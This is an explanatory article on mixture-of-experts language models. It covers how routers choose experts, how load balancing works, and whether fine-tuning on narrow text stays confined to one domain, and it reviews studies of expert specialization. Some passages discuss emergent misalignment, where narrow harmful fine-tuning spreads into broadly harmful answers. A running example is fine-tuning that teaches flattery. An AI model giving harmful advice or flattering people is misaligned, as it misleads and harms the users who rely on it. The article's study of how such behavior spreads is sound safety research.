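# Whether mixture-of-experts routing isolates behaviors by domain or meaning

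## How a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts

In a mixture-of-experts language model, each layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers often adapt such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of texts of one kind, such as medical consultations or contracts. Only some of the experts run on those texts, so fine-tuning might change only those experts. Would the behavior it teaches then appear only on that kind of text, or on other kinds too?

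The mixture-of-experts design lets a model grow in total size while the computation per token stays about the same; it was not meant to keep kinds of text apart. In a dense model, which has no experts, every token passes through all the parameters, so a bigger model needs more computation for every token. A mixture-of-experts model may activate 2 to 15 percent of its parameters for an input, according to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026). No one assigns subjects to the experts, which acquire whatever roles they have in training. *Mixture-of-Experts* (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026) stresses that no expert starts out as "the code expert". Any separation between medical text and contracts is therefore a by-product, and only measurement can show how much there is.

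### One layer, step by step

A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, keeps one vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. That vector is the token's hidden state. Each layer has two parts, and each part computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) uses this notation. The running sum $r$ is the residual stream. The first update comes from attention, which mixes in information from other tokens. The second comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. It maps the vector to a set of intermediate activations (its "neurons"), applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back to the original size.

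A mixture-of-experts layer leaves attention as it was and replaces the single feed-forward network with $E$ experts, each a feed-forward network in its own right, and a router. The router is just a matrix $P$ with one row per expert. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write the computation as follows. The router multiplies the hidden state $h$ (after a normalization step) by its matrix, which gives one score per expert:

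$$g = P h$$

The layer then keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and ignores the rest. It turns the scores into routing weights $s_e$, usually with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. Each selected expert processes $h$, and the layer adds up the results:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top-}k} s_e \, \mathrm{FFN}_e(h)$$

As an invented example, suppose a layer has four experts and selects two, and a hidden state has three components (real models have thousands). The token "dose" in a medical text has the hidden state $h = (2, 1, -1)$, and the token "clause" in a contract has $h = (-1, 1, -1)$.

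| Expert | Row of $P$ | Score for "dose" | Score for "clause" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0.5) | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1, −0.5) | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5, 0) | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For "dose", the layer selects experts 2 and 1, and a softmax over their scores gives routing weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 2 outputs $(1, 0, 0)$ and expert 1 outputs $(0, 4, 0)$, the layer's output is $0.73 \times (1,0,0) + 0.27 \times (0,4,0) = (0.73, 1.08, 0)$. Ignoring normalization, this moves the token's residual stream from $(2, 1, -1)$ to $(2.73, 2.08, -1)$. For "clause", the layer selects experts 3 and 2, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38.

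Expert 1 had the smaller routing weight for "dose" but changed the residual stream more than expert 2 did. This complicates studies that count how often each expert is selected. Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert might output a vector close to zero, so they measure an expert's activity by the size of its output times its routing weight. By that measure, expert 1 scores 1.08 here and expert 2 scores 0.73.

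The router can apply the softmax to the selected experts only, as above, or to all experts. In the example, applying it to all experts gives the two selected ones weights of 0.66 and 0.24 for "dose", and the missing 0.10 belongs to experts that never run. Both versions are in use, but many designs renormalize the selected weights to sum to 1. ElKady and colleagues explain that without this step, when the router's scores are nearly equal, most of the probability falls on unselected experts and the layer's output shrinks for no good reason.

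### The models that recur, and how often they route

Much of the evidence about routing comes from four open models. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) introduced Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model whose weights, training data and code are all public. The third model is gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The fourth is Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose figures Qwen publishes on its own model card.

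| Model | Experts per layer | Active per token | Share active | Parameters, total and active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 25% | 47B, 13B |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 6.9B, 1.3B |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | 20.9B, 3.6B |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.25% | 30.5B, 3.3B |

Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b compute the softmax over only the selected experts, while OLMoE computes it over all 64. Routing is sparser when a smaller share of experts is active, so Qwen3-30B-A3B is the sparsest of the four models and Mixtral the least sparse.

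The model selects experts separately for every token at every layer. Each layer has its own router and its own experts, so "expert 5" in layer 3 is unrelated to "expert 5" in layer 20. Neighboring tokens can take different paths, and so can the same word in different sentences, because its hidden state depends on the surrounding text. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and selects 8 experts in each, which makes 384 selections for a single token. The model doesn't route a document as a whole, so "the experts that medical text uses" is a statistical summary of many such selections.

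### Shared experts and load balancing

Some designs add one or more shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's choices, so a change to a shared expert reaches text of every domain and meaning. Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, the subject of *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), sends each token to one shared expert and 8 of 256 routed experts. ElKady and colleagues write that the shared experts in an earlier design, DeepSeekMoE, are meant to learn broadly useful language patterns so that the routed experts can specialize. Muennighoff and colleagues found shared experts ineffective in their experiments and left them out of OLMoE.

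The other standard ingredient is load balancing. Left alone, a router tends to favor a few experts that did well early in training; those experts get more tokens, improve faster and attract still more tokens, until a layer with 128 experts effectively uses a handful. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) already countered this with an extra training loss that encourages experts to receive roughly equal numbers of examples. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, give a common later form:

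$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \sum_i f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is its average routing probability, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the loss. With four experts used evenly and one active per token, the sum is $4 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = 0.25$. If one expert gets all the tokens and all the routing probability, the sum is 1. The extra loss can interfere with training the model to predict text. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports better balance and better performance from a method without this loss, in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The method adds a bias to each expert's score to shift selection toward underused experts.

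Balancing makes it harder for experts to match subjects neatly. If a layer uses its experts evenly, each one processes the share of all tokens shown in the fourth column of the table above, which is a quarter for Mixtral. If medical text makes up 1 percent of the training data, no balanced expert in any of these four models can be purely medical, because each one processes at least 6.25 percent of all tokens, the share in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

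Lasy and colleagues add an argument about batches, the chunks of text used to compute each training update. Each sequence is mostly about one subject. If a batch covers only a few subjects and the loss pushes the model to use all experts within that batch, tokens on the same subject have to spread over many experts. The argument depends on batches being small, and OLMoE's held 4 million tokens, so it is unclear how much it explains in practice. The loss also only encourages balance, and trained models often use their experts quite unevenly.

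### Specialization, localization, isolation

Three words need fixed meanings before the evidence makes sense, because papers on this subject slide between them.

An expert is specialized to the extent that the tokens it receives, or what it contributes, differ from the layer's average. A list of an expert's most frequent tokens reveals little, because nearly any expert processes many function words such as "the" and "of". If legal text makes up 40 percent of an expert's tokens but only 5 percent of the layer's, the expert is specialized in law. An expert that processes thousands of legal tokens a day is still not specialized in law if they make up the same 5 percent of its tokens.

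A behavior is localized if it depends on a few identifiable experts, so that removing those experts removes the behavior. A behavior taught in one context is isolated if it does not appear in others, and its appearance in contexts unlike the training data is called leakage.

A localized behavior is not necessarily isolated. If a model is fine-tuned on gushing feedback to amateur poets, the resulting flattery might depend entirely on one expert in a middle layer. Deleting that expert would remove the flattery, so the behavior is localized. But if the same expert also runs on tax questions, bug reports and everything else, the flattery could appear there too. Experts of roughly this sort do seem to exist. Wang and colleagues summarize three other studies as agreeing that a compact group of experts takes most of the routing weight in every domain, with only some peripheral experts sensitive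 to the subject. A behavior that depends on such a group, known as a standing committee, may be easy to find but hard to confine to one domain.

A behavior can also be limited to one context without being concentrated in a few experts. For example, a model could flatter only when the conversation is in Finnish, even if the weights that produce the flattery are spread over hundreds of experts and the attention layers. Dense models, which have no router, can learn this kind of conditional behavior, so routing is only one possible source of isolation.

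### Fine-tuning and the two conditions

Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights and adjusts them in small steps to make the new training texts more probable. Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a very common method that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to selected weight matrices. The model then uses $W + BA$ instead of $W$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but a rank-8 addition to it has only 16,000 learned entries. Whoever sets up the run chooses which matrices get an addition, and these may be in attention, the experts, the router or some combination. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that keep the shared layers frozen and update only expert-specific parts or low-rank additions.

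Fine-tuning can teach a model a skill, a fact, or a disposition, which is a general tendency such as flattery or giving harmful advice. In a worrying case called emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task leads to broadly harmful behavior. For example, a model trained only to give bad medical advice might start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine.

Routing could, in principle, prevent that. In the example of "dose" and "clause", suppose that fine-tuning on medical text changes only expert 1. "Clause" does not pass through expert 1, so the layer's output for it stays exactly the same, however large the change. The same holds for the whole model. If no token of a contract is routed to a changed expert at any layer, the first layer produces the same hidden states as before, so the router in the second layer gets the same input and selects the same experts,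 and so on up to the final prediction. The model's behavior on that contract therefore does not change. A dense model offers no such guarantee, which is why the idea is attractive.

Suppose instead that the training changed expert 2. Expert 2 has a weight of 0.38 for "clause" and 0.73 for "dose", so the change reaches the contract at about half the weight it has for "dose".

Routing can thus isolate a behavior only if the router sends tokens from the training texts to different experts than tokens from other texts. The changed weights must also be in experts that the other texts do not use.

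Separation comes in degrees. Qwen3-30B-A3B makes 384 expert selections per token, or 192,000 for a 500-token answer, and it is hardly plausible that none of them picks a changed expert. The exact guarantee will therefore almost never apply. Whether a disposition shows up in other text depends on how often the changed experts run there, how much routing weight they get, and how much of that is enough for the disposition to show.

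An expert that processes none of the training tokens gets no update from them, which helps isolate what the model learns, but many of the weights each token uses are outside the experts. By OpenAI's figures, the expert layers of gpt-oss-20b hold 19.1 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters, or 91 percent, but a token activates only an eighth of the expert parameters, about 2.4 billion. It also uses all 0.64 billion attention parameters and the 0.58 billion that turn the final hidden state into a prediction. About a third of the weights that act on any token therefore act on every token. A LoRA run that modifies only the attention matrices changes only weights in that third, so it makes no difference how cleanly the router sorts medicine from contracts.

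## What a router can tell apart

How cleanly a router can sort medicine from contracts depends on the hidden states that it receives. Because the router is only a matrix, the scores of two tokens with hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ differ by

$$P h_i - P h_j = P (h_i - h_j)$$

Two tokens with the same hidden state therefore get the same experts, even if they come from different texts. The router can amplify, shrink or ignore a difference between hidden states, but the token embeddings, attention and earlier layers have to produce that difference first. In the invented example, the hidden states of "dose" and "clause" differ by $(3, 0, 0)$, and the router turns this into score differences of 3, 1.5, −3 and 0.

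Some differences in the hidden state have no effect on the same router's choices. Adding $(0, 1, 1)$ to the hidden state of "dose" raises all four scores by exactly 0.5. The ranking stays the same, and so do the routing weights, because a softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. If the model used that direction to encode that it is about to flatter someone, this layer would select the same experts for flattering and honest answers. Those experts would still receive different hidden states, though, and could produce different outputs.

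Real routers ignore most directions of the hidden state. With $E$ experts, at most $E - 1$ directions can change the scores relative to one another (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*). That is 7 directions in a Mixtral layer, 31 in gpt-oss-20b, 63 in OLMoE and 127 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, out of thousands. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, use this fact to split each hidden state exactly into a part that the router responds to and a part that cannot affect its choice. They also found that routers respond mostly to the largest components of the hidden state. In six models, the 2 percent of components with the highest activations predicted a token's top expert 38 to 78 percent of the time, against 1 to 4 percent for equally many random components.

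### Similar hidden states lead to similar experts

Wang and colleagues turn the basic observation into a bound, their Proposition 1. Take a large set of hidden states and find the $r$ directions that account for most of their size. Let $\Pi_r$ be the projection that keeps only those directions. Then

$$\|P h_i - P h_j\| \;\le\; \|P \Pi_r\| \, \|\Pi_r (h_i - h_j)\| \;+\; \|P (I - \Pi_r)(h_i - h_j)\|$$

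The left side is the distance between the two tokens' scores. The first term on the right is the distance between their hidden states along the main directions, times the most the router can stretch any such difference. The last term covers the remaining directions and is small when hidden states barely differ there. In that case, two hidden states that are close along the main directions must have close scores.

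The bound is only a ceiling, so two very different hidden states can still have nearly equal scores. Wang and colleagues tested this on 16 sequences of web text, comparing all pairs of tokens at the middle layer of five pretrained models. Pairs with similar hidden states always had similar scores, but pairs with different hidden states had scores anywhere from similar to far apart. The paper's abstract calls hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but the proposition and the data support only "sufficient".

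The pattern also holds for whole texts. Wang and colleagues took 100 sequences of general web text and 100 of mathematical web text, and measured each sequence's average hidden state and how often it used each expert. Sequences with more similar hidden states used the experts in more similar proportions. Two sequences from different sources had less similar hidden states than two from the same source, which is a simple explanation for why texts on different subjects often use different experts.

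Tokens with similar scores can still be sent to different experts, because selection has a sharp cutoff. According to Labzin and colleagues, the selected set cannot change if every score moves by less than half the gap between the last selected expert and the first one left out. For "dose", the second-highest score is 1.5 and the third is 0.5, so the gap is 1 and the selection is safe if every score moves by less than 0.5. For "clause", the gap is only 0.5, so the limit is 0.25. The same small difference in hidden state can therefore change the experts for one token but not for another.

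A router's lower-ranked choices of expert are fragile. Wang and colleagues kept only the strongest 1,200 of 2,048 directions in the tenth layer's hidden states and checked how the expert rankings changed. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked one changed for more than 40 percent of tokens. A weak signal of some behavior in the hidden state could therefore affect routing, but it would probably change only the experts with small routing weights.

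### Load balancing and what all tokens share

Hidden states in the same layer tend to have a lot in common. Proposition 2 of Wang and colleagues concerns what load balancing does to that common part. They write each hidden state as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the same for all tokens and the individual parts $\xi_i$ average out to zero. Their simplified balancing loss measures how far the average routing probabilities are from an even split:

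$$L(P) = \left\| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}(P h_i) - \frac{1}{E} \mathbf{1} \right\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, so the target for every expert is $1/E$. The individual parts cancel in the average, so only $\mu$ can shift the average toward particular experts. The loss is near its minimum only if $\mu$ adds about the same amount to every expert's score, that is, if $P\mu \approx c\,\mathbf{1}$ for some number $c$. The direction $(0, 1, 1)$ in the example has this property. A router trained with this loss learns to ignore what all its tokens have in common when it chooses experts.

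The proof assumes that all scores are close to zero, where a softmax is almost linear, and that the router trains only for balance. Neither assumption holds for a real model, and Wang and colleagues expect real routers to shrink the shared direction without removing it. The part that remains may explain why standing committees exist. Wang and colleagues suspect that these experts respond to information shared across texts, perhaps syntax, and *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) also associates standing committees with syntax and the structure of reasoning. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the proposition may explain why other researchers saw specialization vanish when they balanced over small batches. The shared part changes from one small batch to the next, so the router never settles on useful directions.

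As evidence, they compare gpt-oss-20b, which they describe as trained with a balancing loss, with Trinity-Mini-Base, which was balanced without one. In gpt-oss-20b the hidden states of different tokens grow more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's scores do not. Its router matrix also responds less to the shared direction than to the next strongest ones, as the proposition predicts. Trinity-Mini-Base's router does not suppress the shared direction, but its hidden states do not grow more alike with depth, so it has less to suppress. Its developers also used a different optimizer (Muon instead of AdamW). A second pair, DeepSeek V2 Lite and Moonlight 16B-A3B, shares an architecture but differs in both optimizer and balancing method, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two.

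Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, ran a cleaner comparison. They trained two models of 1 billion parameters from the same starting weights on the same number of tokens, one with a balancing loss (plus a penalty on large router scores) and one with only a bias adjustment. They then measured how similar the rows of the router matrix were to each other. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, came out as follows:

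| Layer | With balancing loss | With bias adjustment only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

Ahrac and colleagues conclude that a balancing loss computed over all experts erodes specialization. They reason that when a token goes to an expert, training changes that expert's row in the router by some multiple of the token's hidden state, so the row becomes a weighted sum of the hidden states its expert has processed. The balancing loss changes every row for every token, so all the rows absorb the same common component. Their similarity figures alone do not establish that specialization erodes, because a component that all rows share adds the same amount to every expert's score and doesn't affect which experts are selected. Selection depends on how much the rows still differ after subtracting their average, which cosine similarity between the raw rows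 doesn't measure.

### The same word in different contexts

At the first layer, a hidden state contains little besides the token itself, and each later layer adds more context. If routing follows hidden states, the choice of expert should depend mainly on the token in early layers and more on the context in later ones.

Wang and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b with the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about code. The two occurrences used largely the same experts in the first layer, but the overlap fell in later layers. A six-token sentence showed the same pattern when placed in an everyday context and in a medical one. These results are limited evidence because they cover only one word and one sentence, but they contradict an earlier claim by the developers of the OpenMoE model that routing ignores context. Wang and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to OpenMoE's insufficient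 training.

Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B write 851 versions of a sorting function from a single prompt and compared the experts used at matching positions in different versions. They measured overlap as the number of experts two positions share divided by the number used by at least one of them. Identical sets score 1, and two random sets of 8 from the 256 routed experts would score about 0.016.

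| Layer | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, different programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| 8 | 0.495 | 0.190 |
| 14 | 0.485 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.437 | 0.194 |
| 38 | 0.401 | 0.118 |

For sets of eight experts, an overlap of 0.71 means about 6.6 are shared, and 0.44 means about 4.9. Token identity still matters more than context at every layer here. But all 851 programs were written for the same request, so their contexts hardly vary, and a real change of subject should have a larger effect.

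Two other studies kept the token fixed and varied what came before it. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) looked at which experts produced the end-of-answer marker in a model's solutions to ten contest problems. Solutions with similar expert use nearly always belonged to the same problem, with under 5 percent mixing between problems. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the most important neurons inside the experts across subjects. These neurons overlapped much more within a subject than between subjects, and most of that gap remained when the comparison included only token types that occur in all the subjects.

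An earlier paper, *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024), found a weaker effect. A word goes to the same experts more consistently when its contexts are similar, but this sensitivity was markedly lower in decoder layers, the kind that make up current chat models. Given the newer results, it is hard to argue that routing ignores context, though the influence of context clearly varies by model and layer.

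### Expert use that is hard to interpret

Hidden states reflect words and contexts, and the router chooses experts based on those states. But Wang and colleagues also report three results that poorly match what people would expect.

One experiment used 30 questions from a February 2025 mathematics tournament, with solutions by 60 models, and recorded which experts the solutions activated in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, the comparison used the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 percent of the expert use. Solutions by different models to the same question shared about 60 percent of these experts. Solutions by one model to different questions overlapped about as much, and repeated solutions by one model to the same question overlapped far more. This held at every layer.

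Routing did respond to content. Changing the question shifted expert use about as much as changing the author of the solution did, so both affected the hidden states. The author's effect could come from wording, formatting, length or the method of solution, and the experiment does not distinguish these. Every text was a solution to a mathematics problem, so the 60 percent figure does not show how much medicine and law overlap in expert use.

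In Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model, expert use on a prompt was a poor guide to expert use on the answer. Wang and colleagues gave the model pairs of requests that differed in one respect: two concepts explained in the same style, one concept explained in plain or in mathematical language, or contest problems to solve in different languages. While the model read the prompts, expert use within each pair was nearly identical. Once it began to answer, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and dropped sharply for others, and the prompt's routing did not predict which. This matters for fine-tuning because a trained behavior shows up in the answers. A study that records experts only on prompts could report that two kinds of request share all their experts when the answers do not.

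In the deep layers of gpt-oss-20b, a 411-token exam question and a 2,500-token encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model read them. To test how general this was, Wang and colleagues deleted all but 12 of the 32 experts in the last layers, keeping the ones used most on a single hand-written paragraph. When they did this to one or two layers, the model's prediction loss rose by less than 10 percent on prompts about four different topics. It rose substantially on text that included answers, so the deleted experts did matter once the model was generating.

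The researchers suspect that gpt-oss-20b routes unrelated text almost identically in its last layers because it starts its answers in a fixed way. In both printed examples, the answer opens with the same control markers and then "We need to", so the last layers may be preparing nearly the same output for any prompt. Removing the chat formatting weakened the effect, and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, an instruction-tuned model without a reasoning phase, did not show it to a comparable degree. In models without the effect, the researchers could produce something similar by repeating the input up to 12 times, which strengthens the shared direction in the hidden states. The effect is therefore not a general property of deep layers, but where it occurs, changing the experts in use there would affect prompts on every subject.

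### Whether a router could detect a disposition

These limits determine whether a disposition can have its own experts. In the model trained on flattering feedback to amateur poets, a router can send flattering and honest feedback to different experts only if the hidden state already differs between the two when it reaches that router. The difference must also lie in one of the few directions that affect the router's scores, and it must be big enough to push some expert over the cutoff. Otherwise, the same experts produce both kinds of feedback, and training has to teach flattery to experts that honest feedback also uses.

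A router does not have to detect flattery to keep it out of other subjects. It may send poetry to different experts than tax questions, and training on flattery about poetry would then change mostly the poetry experts.

Some evidence suggests that routing depends less on behavior than on subject matter. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that routing shifts much less when the response behavior changes and the topic stays the same than when the topic changes. But *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* found that expert use also carried information about the size of the model's reasoning budget, which is a mode of working and not a subject. The result on mathematics solutions also suggests that who wrote a text can affect routing as much as which question it answers.

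Ye and colleagues' split of the hidden state would allow a direct test. They trained probes (simple classifiers) to recover language, token identity and position from each part, and found that in the middle layers all three sat almost entirely in the part that the router cannot use. The same could be done for a disposition:

1. Write pairs of answers to the same prompts that match in topic and length and differ only in the disposition, for example flattering and honest feedback on the same poem.
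2. At each layer, record the hidden states over the whole answer, since prompts are a poor guide, and split them into the two parts.
3. Train a probe for the disposition on each part and test it on subjects that it has not seen. Compare only identical tokens, such as "the" or a full stop, so that the probe cannot succeed by spotting words like "brilliant".
4. Check whether the selected experts differ more between flattering and honest answers than between two honest answers in different words.

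If the probe works only on the part that the router cannot use, that router cannot be separating the disposition. If it works on the other part but the selected experts hardly change, the signal is too weak to change the selection much. Testing one layer would not be enough, because a difference that does not affect one router can affect the next. In Ye and colleagues' models, the part that a router could not use predicted the next layer's top expert 65 to 75 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for the part that it did use.

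Even a clear positive result would show only a correlation. To establish that the disposition drives the routing, an experimenter would have to remove the probe's direction from the hidden state and see whether the router selects different experts. The experimenter would also have to repeat the whole test after fine-tuning, because training changes the hidden states that the routers receive. Routing that did not depend on flattery before fine-tuning might depend on it afterward, or the reverse.

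## Evidence that experts specialize by token type and syntax

Researchers disagree about what trained routers sort tokens by. According to Herbst and colleagues, one camp holds that experts specialize in broad subjects such as coding or biology, and the other holds that they mostly handle surface features of text. The surface-feature view has a long record of evidence, but much of it dates from before 2025 and concerns models that newer ones have since replaced.

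### Early studies, 2017 to 2024

Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, describe a preliminary look at expert roles in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). It covered the encoder, the half of the model that reads the input, in an English-to-French translation model.

*ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022) reports a fuller study of a model trained to fill in blanks. The encoder read text in which marker tokens replaced missing passages, and the decoder wrote those passages. The encoder and decoder each had six mixture-of-experts layers with 32 experts each. The researchers ran a batch of text through the model and inspected by hand which tokens each expert received. In every encoder layer, at least one expert specialized in the marker tokens. Other encoder experts received mainly punctuation, articles and conjunctions, verbs, proper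 names or numbers. Zoph and colleagues warn that they picked these cases out of many that showed no clear pattern.

Zoph and colleagues also measured how widely the router spread the blank markers over the experts. Their measure, entropy, is about 3.5 when all 32 experts get equal shares and falls as the tokens concentrate on fewer experts. In the encoder it was between 1.2 and 2.2, equivalent to an even spread over three to nine experts. In every decoder layer it was 3.4, almost the maximum, and the decoder experts showed no other meaningful specialization. The researchers suspect that the decoder's tokens had too little variety, because the balancing loss worked on groups of tokens and a decoder group held only 456, many of them blank markers, compared with 2,048 in the encoder. Current chat models have only decoder layers, but they are trained on ordinary running text, so this negative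 result does not directly apply to them.

A multilingual version of the model had an expert that handled both "for" and the French "pour", but no expert specialized in one language. Zoph and colleagues attribute the lack of language experts to the small-batch effect of load balancing described earlier, since a group usually held two to four sequences, each in a single language. They tried balancing the load across all groups at once, but this usually made both the balance and the model worse.

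Jiang and colleagues looked for experts in Mixtral that specialize by subject and found almost none. They ran text from The Pile, a large collection divided by source, through the model and counted how often the router chose each of the eight experts for each source at the first, a middle and the last layer (0, 15 and 31). The counts were very similar for physics and mathematics papers from ArXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only DM Mathematics, a set of synthetic exercises, differed slightly, which they attribute to its artificial and narrow language.

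Jiang and colleagues saw regularities when they colored each token in small samples of text by its top expert. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers, and the tokens that make up a word such as "Question" often shared an expert. They concluded that expert choice follows syntax more than subject. However, in the middle layer, neighboring tokens had the same top expert 24 to 28 percent of the time, compared with the 12.5 percent expected by chance. In the first layer, the figure was only about 14 percent. Neighboring tokens are usually of different types, so the router in the middle layer was probably responding to something that the passage had in common.

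*OpenMoE* (Xue and colleagues, 2024) made the strongest claim that experts specialize by token identity, which it called context-independent specialization. The router used the 32 experts in each layer about evenly across the sources in the model's training data, except that expert 21 slightly favored code and expert 10 slightly favored books. But the ending "ed" and the token "an" each went to the same few experts, however much the surrounding text varied. One expert favored "can", "will" and "would", and another favored "have", "has" and "had". Token preferences also explained most of the apparent subject preferences. Expert 21 attracted code and mathematics because it favored "=", "and" and the newline, which are common in both.

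They also found that the router settled early. Across saved versions of the model from different points in training, the experts chosen for the tokens "ed" and "an" hardly changed, even though the team had meanwhile cut the share of code in the data from 52 to 20 percent and changed the training objective. They argue that once an expert has learned to process a token type, sending that token elsewhere raises the prediction loss, so training restores the original routing.

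Xue and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that fine-tuning leaves routing much as it was. Their model limits how many tokens each expert can process and drops the excess. It dropped far more tokens on instruction-following text than on its training text, and fine-tuning on instructions did not fix this. The evidence is indirect because they counted dropped tokens and did not compare expert choices before and after fine-tuning.

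Later evidence, including the "apple" test on gpt-oss-20b, has weakened the claim that routing ignores context. There is better support for the milder claim that some experts specialize in particular token types. Muennighoff and colleagues measured how often each expert in the seventh layer of OLMoE was the top choice for each token type. One expert was the top choice for 98 percent of the occurrences of "Jesus", 90 percent of "God" and 80 percent of "Quran". Two others focused on connecting words such as "Then" and "Therefore", and a fourth on units such as "GHz". This kind of specialization was stronger in OLMoE than in Mixtral. Because the religious words mostly occur in religious texts, the percentages cannot show whether the router responds to the words or to the subject.

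### Studies since 2025

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2025), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested whether experts specialize by syntax. They ran 5,000 English sentences, about 116,000 tokens, through six open models and recorded which experts processed each token at every layer. In Mixtral, this path consists of 64 experts, two for each of 32 layers. They then trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech (noun, verb, punctuation and so on) from its path alone.

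They also computed a specialization score for each part of speech in each layer. They took the experts that processed the most of its tokens, choosing as many experts as the model activates per token, and calculated the share of its tokens that those experts handled.

| Model | Accuracy from all selected experts | Accuracy from top expert only | Specialization score | Score under even use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
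| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.89 | 0.88 | 48.5% | 12.5% |
| DBRX | 0.86 | 0.83 | 51.9% | 25.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 50.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.82 | 0.79 | 38.9% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 43.6% | 9.4% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 48.8% | 12.5% |

Paths clearly carry information about part of speech. Guessing each word's most common part of speech does better still, at 0.91, although that method uses the word itself, which the neural network is not given. It is therefore unclear whether the network learned any grammar. If early routing depends mostly on the token, a path partly identifies the word, and the word mostly determines the part of speech. Two details fit this explanation. In three of the models, accuracy dropped more when the researchers removed the early layers from the path than when they removed the late ones. They also split training and test data by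 token, so the same word could occur in both. Words that can be either noun or verb, such as "plant", would make a better test, because the token alone does not determine their part of speech.

Another weakness of the specialization score is that it rises whenever a layer uses its experts unevenly. If two of Mixtral's eight experts took half of all selections in a layer, every part of speech would score at least 50 percent there, even if no expert preferred any of them. Antoine and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing the mix of parts of speech at each expert with the mix in the whole corpus. Their measure, KL divergence, is zero when the two mixes are identical. It averaged 0.21 for DBRX and 0.23 for Mixtral, against 0.53 to 0.73 for the other four models. So experts do specialize beyond what uneven use explains, but much less in DBRX and Mixtral than in the others. These results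 cover only text that the models read, and expert use on prompts can be a poor guide to expert use on answers.

Newer results on languages differ from those in *ST-MoE*. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) compared expert use between English, Chinese and Arabic and found the most overlap in the middle layers and less toward both ends of the network. Languages differ partly in their token types, which would explain the lower overlap in the early layers, where hidden states still mostly reflect the input tokens.

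*Self-Routing* (2026) describes a model that takes expert scores from designated components of the hidden state instead of using a router matrix. Over 4.5 million tokens of web text, the 20 token types each expert received most often formed stable groups from the middle layers on, such as punctuation, function words, numbers and pieces of words. The groups were noisier in early layers, the opposite of what we would expect if token identity mattered only at the start. But lists of frequent tokens are weak evidence of specialization.

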